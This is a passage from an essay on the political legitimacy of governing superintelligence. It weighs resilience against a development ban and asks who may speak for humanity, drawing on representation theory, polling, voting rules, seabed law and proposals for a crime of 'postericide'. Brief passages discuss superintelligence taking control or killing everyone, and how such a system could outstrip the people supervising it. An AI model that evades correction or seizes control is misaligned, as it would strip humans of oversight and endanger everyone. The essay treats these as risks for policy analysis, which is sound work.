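The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses computer security as its model for resilience. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at fixing it. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders as well as attackers have gained from them. Governments could pay for the same protection for schools, hospitals and power grids. Against engineered germs, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and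 track dangerous materials, which would help whether the attacker used AI or a textbook. The essay contrasts this approach with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it had to abandon. Those restrictions would have held back online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies to do ordinary work well, and that the American government is bad at this. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds a similar gap in safety policies for the most advanced AI, which concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect what everyone should do when prevention fails. He attributes this to incentives, since whoever pays for a sturdier system shares the benefit with everybody else. He suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning by agreeing on protocols in advance and creating a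 permanent forum for coordination.

The main objection to relying on resilience is that a hospital can restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack, but humanity could not recover if a superintelligence killed everyone or took control for good. The drafters add that attackers may have the advantage for some technologies, that defences may arrive too late even where they would eventually work, and that a superintelligence might invent weapons nobody has thought to defend against.

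This objection is right about recovery, but resilience also includes withstanding harm. An AI that wanted to release a plague would still need someone to sell it the DNA, and secure power grids would be harder to seize. People also disagree about whether such obstacles would stop something far cleverer than their designers. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat superintelligence as all-powerful. They have a point, since intelligence alone isn't enough to build a laboratory. But their evidence about slow organisations comes from technologies that were not trying to get round those organisations.

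The two programmes can also start together. In the first stage the drafters sketch, the United States and China would make a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and pay for research on inspection methods. A government could do all of that while screening DNA orders and repairing hospital computers, and none of it needs a supreme emergency to justify it. The ban on training is different, because a halt lasting decades would be very hard to justify unless superintelligence could get past every defence at once, in which case resilience couldn't replace the ban.

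## Who can speak for humanity

Showing that the powers in the draft agreement are justified would not show who should hold them. The agreement gives the most important ones to the United States and China, whose governments most of the world's people had no part in choosing. Premise 6 is that someone can exercise such powers with authority, which is supposed to come from humanity. But anyone can claim to speak for humanity. Scientists, campaigners, religious leaders, companies and governments have all invoked humanity when talking about AI, often to support different policies.

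### Representatives nobody elected

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined two common ideas of what makes someone a representative. One is authorisation, which means that people choose her beforehand to act for them, as a client hires a lawyer. The other is accountability, which means that she has to answer to them afterwards, as a senator has to face the voters. Pitkin thought both ideas left out what the representative does in between. A senator could win an election fairly, ignore her voters for six years and lose the next one, and she would have met both conditions. So Pitkin added that a representative must act in people's interests and respond to what they want.

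The people who invoke humanity do badly on the first two conditions:

| Who speaks | Who gave them their position | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| A famous scientist | a university | the university |
| A campaign group's director | a board, with donors' money | the board |
| A religious leader | a church | the church, if anyone |
| The head of an AI company | a board and investors | the board and investors |
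| An elected president | one country's voters | the same voters or their parliament |

The Pope leads about 1.4 billion Catholics, but they didn't elect him and can't dismiss him. An elected president comes closest to Pitkin's model of representation, but only for one country.

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Michael Saward, another political theorist, starts from what people do in practice and treats representation as a claim that someone makes and others accept or reject. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, and admitted that they hadn't asked him to. An election is one good way to support such a claim, but people can also accept a spokesman they never voted for.

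Saward separates the audience, the people who hear a claim, from the constituency, the people it is about. In March 2026 a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of state issued a declaration (published in Chinese as The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能*, 2026). They called on governments to manage AI urgently in the public interest, and wrote that people generally expect governments to regulate companies for public safety. The declaration's audience is ministers and journalists. A farmer in Bolivia is part of the constituency but may never hear of the declaration, so her silence doesn't mean she accepts it.

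Some people avoid this problem by not claiming to represent humanity. The signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto wrote as members of the species, not as its appointed representatives. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They can speak as people who know the technology. Nobody needs a mandate to warn others of a danger, but a person who wants to decide what others may do about it does.

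Knowing more about a risk doesn't give someone the authority to speak for humanity. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* borrows the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best has a right to rule. If Yoshua Bengio's estimate of the risk is right, it would help people decide what to do, but it wouldn't entitle him to decide for them.

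### A risk to everyone

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This explains why people in a town should vote on the town's affairs, and why a neighbouring town might deserve a say about a shared river. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), pointed out a problem with the simplest version. Who is affected depends on what the voters choose, so we would need to know the result before we knew who could vote. The principle therefore has to include everyone who might be affected by any of the options. Goodin concluded that nearly everyone in the world should have a say in nearly everything.

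Many people would reject the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a counterexample: if four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all four, but none of them gets a vote because her marriage is hers to decide. The example doesn't help a company that wants to launch superintelligence, because nobody has a similar right to gamble with other people's lives. A launch that might kill everyone might affect everyone in much the same way, so the principle applies unusually clearly, and everyone should have a say. The principle also gives everyone a say in a ban, because a ban might keep a life-saving medicine from them.

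"A say" could still mean a hearing, a vote or a veto.

Under unanimity, each person has a veto. If only one person in a million would refuse any proposal at all, 8,200 people would veto the launch of a superintelligence. If a ban also needed unanimous consent, 8,200 refusals would block that too. The outcome therefore depends entirely on what happens when people fail to agree, and a unanimity rule doesn't establish what that should be.

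A majority can at least reach a decision, but it may gamble with the minority's lives. Take the earlier invented case in which superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life and carry a 30 percent risk of killing us all. Suppose people vote only on how many years they can expect to live. Someone with *L* years left gains from the launch if

0.7 × (*L* + 20) > *L*

which is true for anyone with fewer than about 47 years left. A person of about 30 has roughly that long, and half the world's people are around that age or younger. If everyone voted, the result would be close to a tie. If only adults voted, the launch would win by about two to one, and the children, who lose most from the bet, would have had no vote. Even a two-thirds requirement might not save them. People who lose an ordinary election can also try again at the next one, which is a large part of why they accept the result.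 After an extinction there would be no next election.

Agreement among states has a different flaw, which is that it can give people very unequal weight. If each state has one vote, Tuvalu's 10,000 people count for as much as India's 1.46 billion. The 97 least populous members of the United Nations are a majority of its 193 members but have roughly 4 percent of the world's people. Many governments have also never won a free election, so their votes are weak evidence of what their citizens want.

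Requiring a majority of both countries and people would help. The European Union requires most of its laws to have the support of 55 percent of its governments, representing 65 percent of its people. The same rule for the whole world would require the support of 107 states, representing about 5.3 billion people. India and China together could just about block a proposal, and so could any 87 small countries. The rule would be slow, and people in each country could still die because of a decision they voted against. But it would stop two powerful states from taking the risk on everyone else's behalf.

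### Whether a launch needs a stronger mandate

People who want to impose a risk of extinction need a stronger mandate than people who ask them to refrain, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate but the patient needs no one's consent to decline. A company needs no mandate to decide against building superintelligence. A coalition that forces other companies to stop does need one, but it is protecting third parties who never agreed to the danger, and voters can lift the ban if they come to regret it.

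However, Bostrom stressed that delay also causes deaths. For people who die during a ban, it is as irreversible as a launch that went wrong. A woman who dies of cancer in the third year of a ban can't benefit when voters lift it in the fourth.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence owe an answer to people who object to it, and drug testing suggests one. Regulators make companies test a drug before selling it, and some patients die waiting. Few people think the regulator needs each patient's consent. A dying patient can sometimes take an untested drug, which seems fair because she risks only herself. The risk from superintelligence would fall on everyone, so nobody could accept it for herself alone.

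The mandates for a launch and a ban aren't equal, but the deaths are a good reason to require supporters of a ban to seek fresh approval. Suppose a launch requires two-thirds of the vote, renewing the ban requires half, and 55 percent of voters want to launch. The ban then lapses, but nobody has permission to launch, so someone has to decide in advance which rule prevails. If a launch needs the stronger mandate, the ban on launching should stay until two-thirds of voters want to lift it. Its supporters would then need fresh approval only for the harsher enforcement powers.

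### What the exposed are owed

People exposed to a risk can ask for a share of the benefits as well as a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. They extend this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", which says that policymakers should consider compensating people for the *chance* of harm, especially when the harm would kill them and they could not be paid afterwards. In a footnote they warn against applying this too strictly, since charging innovators for the risks they create without crediting them for the good they do to others could discourage useful experiments.

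They also offer a more self-interested reason to share. Nobody knows yet who will build superintelligence, and an extra thousand dollars matters much less to a rich person than to a poor one. Almost everyone would therefore gain from agreeing now to share the winnings later, as a kind of insurance. The same applies to power. They write that most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of control over ten people's lives. If the economy grew as much as they think it might, a small fraction of it would pay for a great deal of sharing.

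Paying people in advance would be much harder. American regulators typically value safety measures at roughly $13 million for each death avoided. At that rate, compensation for a 10 percent risk of death would be $1.3 million a person, or about $10.7 quadrillion for everyone, around 90 years of the world's economic output. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would be $1,300 a person, or about 9 percent of one year's output in total. Developers could lower the total by valuing lives in poor countries at less, as economists often do, but then the girl in Azerbaijan would count for less than a Californian. At the levels of risk many experts estimate, developers could only promise her a share of the eventual gains, which she would receive only if she survived and they kept their word.

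Compensation doesn't replace consent either. Nobody may take a stranger's kidney without consent, even if they pay generously for it. Bostrom and colleagues present benefit-sharing as one of several desirable features of a policy, and they don't suggest that it would settle whether anyone may put the girl at risk.

### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

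Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists some of the first signatories. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Pope's adviser on AI, two evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. They don't represent a single political party. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute showed 134,015 signatures, or about one for every 61,000 people on Earth. In the introduction to the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the organisers say they aim to make it widely known that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush, a claim the signatures support very well.

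Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, claimed much more. He said no AI developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." In Saward's terms, Aguirre made a claim about humanity to an audience of journalists and politicians. His evidence was a poll of 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people.

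The poll is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm recruited people by text message and from a panel, questioned them online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Before asking about superhuman AI, the pollsters described it as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They also told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. The answers break down like this:

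| When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 34% |
| An answer the pollsters classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |

The remaining 4 percent presumably weren't sure. The first two rows add up to the 64 percent that the campaign publicised. Fortune (2025) reported this figure as agreement that superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it is provably safe, which obscures the fact that 30 percent said never. The Statement's second condition is "strong public buy-in". If that meant two-thirds of Americans, and those 30 percent never changed their minds, about 95 percent of everyone else would have to agree.

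The 5 percent figure is weaker. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents it as support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but it counts only respondents who chose "as quickly as possible". Those who chose normal business processes might also be content with the status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the remainder to say that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that remainder includes people who chose normal business processes, gave ambiguous answers or didn't know.

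Wording made a large difference even within the survey. In another question, 39 percent of the people who knew least about AI's current abilities supported "unrestricted development" of advanced AI. People with this little knowledge were 15 percent of the sample, so those among them who supported unrestricted development were nearly 6 percent of all respondents. Slow, heavily regulated development had the support of 73 percent of respondents, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven, so many people must have supported both.

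The results of American polls from 2026 also depend on the options offered. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support in September for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, the AI Policy Institute (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters a choice of approaches, and most preferred safety measures to either a ban or unrestricted development. These results are compatible if people want superintelligence stopped and ordinary AI slowed, but they are a poor basis for saying exactly what Americans have agreed to.

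The Statement's single sentence doesn't specify whose buy-in counts, how much is enough or who would measure it. Not all its signatories read it the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which covers the condition about scientists but not the one about public buy-in. The public could refuse even a safe superintelligence, for instance because people didn't want machines to run their economy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both called superintelligence completely unnecessary, which suggests they might vote against a safe one.

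Requiring public consent is still better than not requiring it, because scientists can't settle the question alone. To make the requirement usable, the drafters would have to specify a voting rule and include people outside America.

### What the rest of the world thinks

Little of the evidence from other countries is about superintelligence. In August 2025, Ready Research's database *AI Public Opinion Polling* listed five questions about banning it, all asked by one organisation in a single country. Lau and Nugroho wrote in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI existed yet. Gallup was asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026. Lau and Nugroho explained that a question about AI may be clear in one country but confuse people in another, because awareness and use vary so much.

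The best evidence on what the public thinks about the risk of extinction from AI comes from rich Western countries. Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* reports a Politico poll from September 2026 in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. In each country, between 55 and 65 percent of people rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as at least moderate, and 12 percent on average thought it almost inevitable. Support for slowing AI down ranged from 45 to 51 percent, so no country had a clear majority for it, while 31 to 40 percent wanted more powerful models for the good they might do.

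Elsewhere people are more positive about AI in general. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more adults felt positive than negative about it in 34 of 37 countries Gallup had polled. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) found the most optimism in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in North America and Europe. In a nine-country survey described by Social Europe, half of Americans called AI's effects on society negative, compared with 35 percent of people in continental Europe.

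These results are compatible with the American poll, since a Vietnamese student who likes her translation app may still not want anyone to build a superintelligence. People outside the West also worry about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. But these surveys don't show what humanity as a whole thinks about superintelligence, because no one has put that question to people worldwide.

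The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) reported that 55 percent of people globally, and 81 percent in India, wanted their country to cooperate on global challenges even if it meant compromising on some national interests. That is encouraging for international governance in general, but less so for a council made up of the United States and China. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, more people trusted their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

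### Those who cannot answer

The all-affected principle seems to include people who haven't been born, since a launch might prevent them from existing or give them much better lives. But they can't answer a poll, authorise anyone to speak for them or vote anyone out, and only living people can judge a claim to speak for them. Supporters of a ban can say that future people want humanity to survive, and supporters of a launch can say that future people want to be born into a world without disease, but future people can't dispute either claim.

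Giving future people votes by proxy would make this worse. If each of the 10^17 future lives in Kent's rough estimate had a vote, they would outnumber the living by about 12 million to one, and whoever cast their votes would decide every vote. A trustee with limited powers makes more sense. She might be able to delay a launch and make its supporters answer her objections in public, much as a lawyer can speak for a baby in court without deciding the case.

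If nobody alive can represent everybody, a superintelligence might be able to do so by interviewing all eight billion of us in our own languages and finding a policy that almost everyone could accept. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* tests the idea of giving a superintelligence limited authority over people. It applies six conditions, including accountability and whether people can correct or shut down the authority, and finds structural failures on four. Better design might repair two of these failures by limiting what the system may decide and making the institutions around it more robust.

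The other two failures are deeper. In a tradition that comes from the philosopher John Rawls, a government has to give reasons that citizens can follow, and people might not be able to follow a superintelligence's. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's view, people are unfree if someone *could* interfere with them at will, even if she never does, so a kind superintelligence that nobody could resist would still dominate them. Countries do hand power to central banks, which know more about money than most voters, but a parliament can watch a central bank's results and change its mandate. That kind of oversight would be harder with a superintelligence, because it would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it.

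This is a strong case against a machine ruler, but a weaker one against using AI to translate, summarise and find compromises that people then vote on. In any case, no superintelligence could authorise its own creation, because people have to decide whether to build one before it exists.

### Whose humanity?

Some critics object to the word "humanity" itself. The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in *The Concept of the Political* (1932) that humanity as such cannot fight a war, because it has no enemy, at least on this planet. When a state says it fights for humanity, it claims the word for itself and denies it to the other side, who become enemies of the human race. This can make a war crueller, because people feel they owe such enemies nothing. Adapting a remark by the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, Schmitt wrote that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. He joined the Nazi Party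 the following year, which makes him a poor moral authority, but his warning deserves an answer because, under the draft agreement, a state that bombed a foreign data centre could say it had acted for all of us.

Hobson and Corry apply Schmitt's lesson to existential risk, arguing that whoever defines humanity also chooses how to protect it. They recall that colonial powers excluded some people from "humanity" by classing them as savages, and that people justified much past violence as serving humanity and civilisation. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, like an army at the border, from a risk, which is only a possibility of future harm. Such possibilities are everywhere, so security officials who treat every risk as a threat will always have a reason for emergency powers. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would end up protecting itself.

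Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a related complaint in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that the most influential scholars of existential risk combine three unusual beliefs: that people should go beyond human biology, that we should maximise total well-being, and that the far future matters most. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and rich donors pay for a disproportionate share of it, yet its members often speak about humanity as a whole.

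These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange. They accept that an unpopular belief may be true, but they object to letting a few people's unpopular beliefs decide which risks everyone else should run.

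Climate scholars disagree about whether humanity as a whole is to blame for global warming. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argued in *The Climate of History* (2009) that warming forces us to think of ourselves as a species, because in the end the rich have no lifeboats. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg replied in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014) that the species as a whole didn't burn the coal. In the early twenty-first century, they wrote, the richest 7 percent of people produced half of all carbon dioxide emissions, while the poorest 45 percent produced only 7 percent. They added that the rich would have lifeboats for a long time yet, and pointed to the contrast between rich and poor districts of a flooded city. Chakrabarty later answered that inequality can't be the whole explanation, because if everyone had shared the same fossil fuels fairly, more people would have burned them and the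 planet would be hotter.

Malm and Hornborg's point about blame fits AI even better than it fits the climate. Billions of people burn some fuel, but only a few companies are trying to build superintelligence, and the girl in Azerbaijan has no part in that work. Their point about lifeboats doesn't fit the worst case, in which a superintelligence tries to kill everyone. Mark Beall, who signed the Statement, mentioned technology leaders who build doomsday bunkers. A bunker might protect its owner from riots or a plague, but it would hardly protect him from a superintelligence that was trying to kill him. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, money would buy protection for much longer.

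Superintelligence could harm all of humanity, but it is misleading to say that humanity is responsible for the danger. The case for governing superintelligence depends only on who could be harmed. Unequal blame even strengthens that case, because it suggests that the companies creating the danger, and the countries that host them, should bear most of the burden of preventing it.

The complaint about unusual beliefs has a similar answer. A person doesn't need a theory about the far future to object to being killed. In the six countries Politico polled, most people already see at least a moderate risk. Cremer and Kemp's criticism is much stronger against someone who invokes humanity's vast potential to justify gambling with the lives of people now alive.

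Schmitt, Hobson and Corry are harder to answer, because they are right that the powerful can hide behind the word "humanity". But the powerful can also hide behind "the nation" or "the people", and voters have responded by demanding elections, not by giving up those words. Schmitt also allowed that humanity could have an enemy from beyond this planet, and a superintelligence trying to kill everyone would be the first serious candidate for an enemy of the whole species. But anyone who wanted to stop it in time would have to use force against other people, who would be entitled to ask who had authorized it.

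Cremer and Kemp want people to deliberate as well as answer surveys. One way would be to draw a thousand people by lot from the whole world, pay for their travel and interpreters, and let them question Bengio, Bostrom and the heads of the AI companies for several weeks. About 180 of them would be Indian and 40 American, and probably one would come from Azerbaijan. Nobody would have elected them, so they would have no right to order an air strike or approve a launch. But after hearing the evidence, they could say how large a risk of death they would accept for a cure for ageing, and governments would find their answer harder to dismiss than a poll of Americans.

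## Institutions that already act in humanity's name

No one has been elected to represent humanity, but the International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica, has had a legal duty to act on its behalf since 1994. Radio astronomers, criminal courts, two AI companies and several parts of the United Nations also act in humanity's name, usually on a weaker basis. We can compare them by asking four questions about each: who gave it authority, who can remove or correct the people in charge, who can take it to court, and what happens when someone powerful refuses to cooperate.

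### The seabed that belongs to everyone

The International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, acts on humanity's behalf in managing seabed minerals that lie outside any country's control. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each coastal country controls the seabed near its own shores, and the seabed beyond is "the Area". It includes the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico, where potato-sized lumps of rock contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Article 137, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, forbids any state, company or person to claim part of the Area. All rights in its resources are "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". A company can own the minerals only after it brings them up under the Authority's rules.

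Governments gave the Authority this mandate. The International Seabed Authority's *Madam Secretary-General shares advancements in the work of the ISA* (2026) counts 172 parties to the convention, 171 states and the European Union, and every party is automatically a member of the Authority. It is less clear who "mankind" is. Article 140 requires the Authority to share the benefits of mining fairly, with particular attention to developing countries, but on one legal reading only states can be the beneficiaries. *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025) cites an estimate that all the world's seabed minerals are worth $20 trillion, or about $2,400 a person before mining costs. A farmer in Chad can't claim a share from the Authority. Her government might receive some money if the members ever agree how to divide it, but it might not spend that money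 on her.

Member states can correct the Authority. They all sit in its Assembly, with one vote each, and they elect the Secretary-General and a Council of 36. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Structure and Mandate of the Council*, four seats go to large consumers of the metals, four to countries that have invested heavily in seabed mining, four to large exporters that mine the same metals at home, and six to developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states. The Assembly spreads the other eighteen among the world's regions. Each group of four counts as a separate chamber when the Council votes, and the developing countries in the groups of six and eighteen form a fourth.

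The Council tries to reach consensus first. If it can't, the voting rules give a few members a great deal of power. They come from the United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority*, as amended by the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994). If all 36 members vote, they work like this:

| What the Council wants to do | What it needs | Fewest members that can prevent it |
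|---|---|---|
| Adopt rules for mining | no formal objection | 1 |
| Decide most other matters of substance | two-thirds, and no chamber with a majority against | 3 |
| Reject a mining plan that its expert commission recommends | two-thirds, and a majority in every chamber | 2 |

Under the rule in the last row, 34 members can vote against a company's plan and still lose if the other two hold half the seats in one of the small chambers. If the Council doesn't decide in time, normally 60 days, the plan is approved. The Authority therefore finds it hard both to approve rules for mining and to refuse a plan its experts have recommended.

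The 1994 agreement was meant to satisfy the United States, which had objected to the original terms. It offers a Council seat to the country that had the world's largest economy when the convention came into force. That country was the United States, which still hasn't joined more than thirty years later and so hasn't taken the seat.

Disputes can go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. According to ITLOS's *Contentious Proceedings Before the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, the chamber is open to states, the Authority, and companies that a state sponsors to work in the Area. A farmer in Chad can't use it, although the minerals are supposed to be partly hers. The judges can't strike down the Authority's rules or substitute their judgment for its discretion.

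### The American licences

In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed. Within days the American subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied to the US ocean agency, NOAA. Two sister companies, in Nauru and Tonga, already had contracts with the International Seabed Authority to explore much of the same ground.

The United States isn't a party to the convention, and an American law lets NOAA license US citizens to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, according to a rule the agency published in the Federal Register in January 2026. Congress passed that law in 1980 as a stopgap until a treaty came into force. It disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed.

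The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Reis de Carvalho, replied that no state, even one that never ratified the convention, may exploit these minerals outside it. The European Commission and China agreed. American officials have themselves often said that much of the convention reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty, but those statements don't necessarily cover the part about mining.

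The Metals Company fairly complains that the Authority has been very slow. The Authority began work on its mining rules in 2014. Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish, and the deadline passed in 2023. The treaty then required the Council to consider applications even without finished rules, but the Council keeps saying that nobody should mine until the rules exist. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that members still hadn't agreed in July 2026 on how to share the money, and put off the talks until March 2027. The company's head, Gerard Barron, calls the delay a deliberate strategy. He may be partly right, since 45 countries want a moratorium or a pause, and a single objection on the Council can block the rules.

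The Authority could do nothing directly to the United States, so in July 2025 it opened an inquiry into the sister companies in Nauru and Tonga. The companies took the Authority to court, in the first contentious cases the Chamber had ever heard. The judges let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to give the companies the relevant information about its suspicions and a reasonable time to answer (Antsygina, 2026, *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*). Days later the Council extended the Nauru company's contract for five years, because the inquiry had so far found nothing against it.

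The Metals Company therefore has a contract from the Authority, which acts on mankind's behalf, to explore an area that the company is also asking the United States for permission to mine. Antsygina notes that the Authority can still cancel a contract for serious and persistent violations. The judges haven't yet decided whether a company can be responsible for what its American sister company does.

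Meanwhile the American scheme is growing quickly. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that companies had applied for or received US rights to a stretch of ocean between Hawaii and Mexico about half the size of the area the international community had set aside for mining. Most of the applications came within eighteen months, whereas the Authority has been issuing licences for 25 years. Some of the American claims overlap with areas the Authority reserves for the benefit of developing countries.

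Conservation groups sued NOAA in September 2026. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), their case is that NOAA didn't release documents that American law requires it to show the public. The case doesn't depend on the rights of mankind. In November, Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that The Metals Company expected NOAA's decision on its permit by mid-December.

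This is a discouraging precedent for a global AI regulator. The Authority has nearly everything such a regulator could want, including an explicit mandate, 171 member states and a court, yet one country that stayed out could still open a rival licensing office. The members have some leverage, because Article 137 bars them from recognising claims to minerals taken outside the rules, and a smelter in a member state might refuse to buy metal whose ownership is disputed. Similar leverage might not work against a company that built a superintelligence in defiance of the world, because it wouldn't necessarily need a customer.

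### Who would answer a signal from space

Astronomers have tried to settle in advance who would speak for Earth. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics, a society of space scientists and engineers, adopted a declaration on what to do after detecting an alien signal. Under the declaration, an astronomer who thinks she has found one should check it, tell her colleagues and then tell the public, and nobody should reply before international consultations. Under a stricter 2010 revision, signatories agree not to reply without the guidance and consent of a broadly representative body such as the United Nations.

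Scientists wrote the declaration on their own authority and can revise it whenever they like. No court can enforce it, so anyone with a powerful enough transmitter could ignore it. The UN has no procedure for giving the consent the declaration mentions.

People have sent messages without asking anyone. In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues used a telescope in Puerto Rico to beam out a message that included a picture of a human figure. Britain's Astronomer Royal, Martin Ryle, protested that it might attract hostile attention. In 2008 a radar station in the Norwegian Arctic transmitted an advertisement for Doritos. The declaration wouldn't have stopped either transmission, because it applies only to replies. Some of its supporters drafted similar principles for messages that aren't replies, but governments never adopted them.

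The declaration is still right that finding the signal doesn't give someone the right to answer it. Under a similar rule for AI, the first company able to build a superintelligence wouldn't get to decide whether to launch it. Astronomers could agree on their rule easily because nobody had found a signal or was making money from the search, whereas AI companies would have to accept theirs after spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

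### Humanity in the law

International lawyers use "humanity" for at least two different things. The *common heritage of mankind* is mostly about property. It means that nobody may take a place or its resources for themselves, and that everyone should benefit from their use. The idea applies to the seabed, and a 1979 treaty also applied it to the Moon, but the United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty.

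The Allies prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg for *crimes against humanity*, and the International Criminal Court in The Hague can try such crimes today. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the court, defines a crime against humanity as an act such as murder, torture or enslavement, committed knowingly as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A militia that massacres the people of a dozen villages commits a crime against humanity, even though it doesn't endanger most of the species. Lawyers disagree about whether the name means that such acts violate something in every person or that they concern everyone.

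Under this definition, a company that accidentally killed everyone on Earth would not have committed a crime against humanity, because it didn't attack anyone.

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has proposed a new crime that would cover this case. In *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), she calls it "postericide" and defines it as intentional or reckless conduct that is fit to bring about human extinction. As with drunk driving, the offence is taking the risk, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to wait for the extinction to happen.

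McKinnon had climate change largely in mind, but the idea suits superintelligence better in one respect, because one superintelligence might be enough to end the species. Hardly any single company's emissions could do that, so an oil firm's lawyer could argue that the firm's conduct wasn't "fit" to cause extinction.

Recklessness, which usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, would be harder to judge. A developer who has said publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe can hardly deny knowing about the danger. A developer who never looked into the risk would have a better defence, so the law might reward companies for not investigating unless it treated that failure as reckless too. A developer could also argue that the risk was justified because a less careful rival would otherwise have built superintelligence first. Judges would then have to decide how much risk is too much,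 a question AI experts haven't settled.

The court would also have trouble reaching the people who matter most. Its member states elect the judges and can remove them, but the United States, China and Russia aren't members. In 2025 the American government imposed sanctions on several of the judges. Before the court could prosecute postericide, members would have to add it to the treaty, and the new crime wouldn't bind members that rejected the change. McKinnon's proposal would be more useful, at least at first, if individual countries made postericide a crime under their own laws. California could enforce such a law against the companies in San Francisco without waiting for the court.

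### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its 2018 charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A trustee who manages an orphan's money, for example, has a fiduciary duty to the orphan, who can sue if the trustee spends the money on herself. Because humanity can't sue OpenAI, the value of the company's promise depends on who can enforce it.

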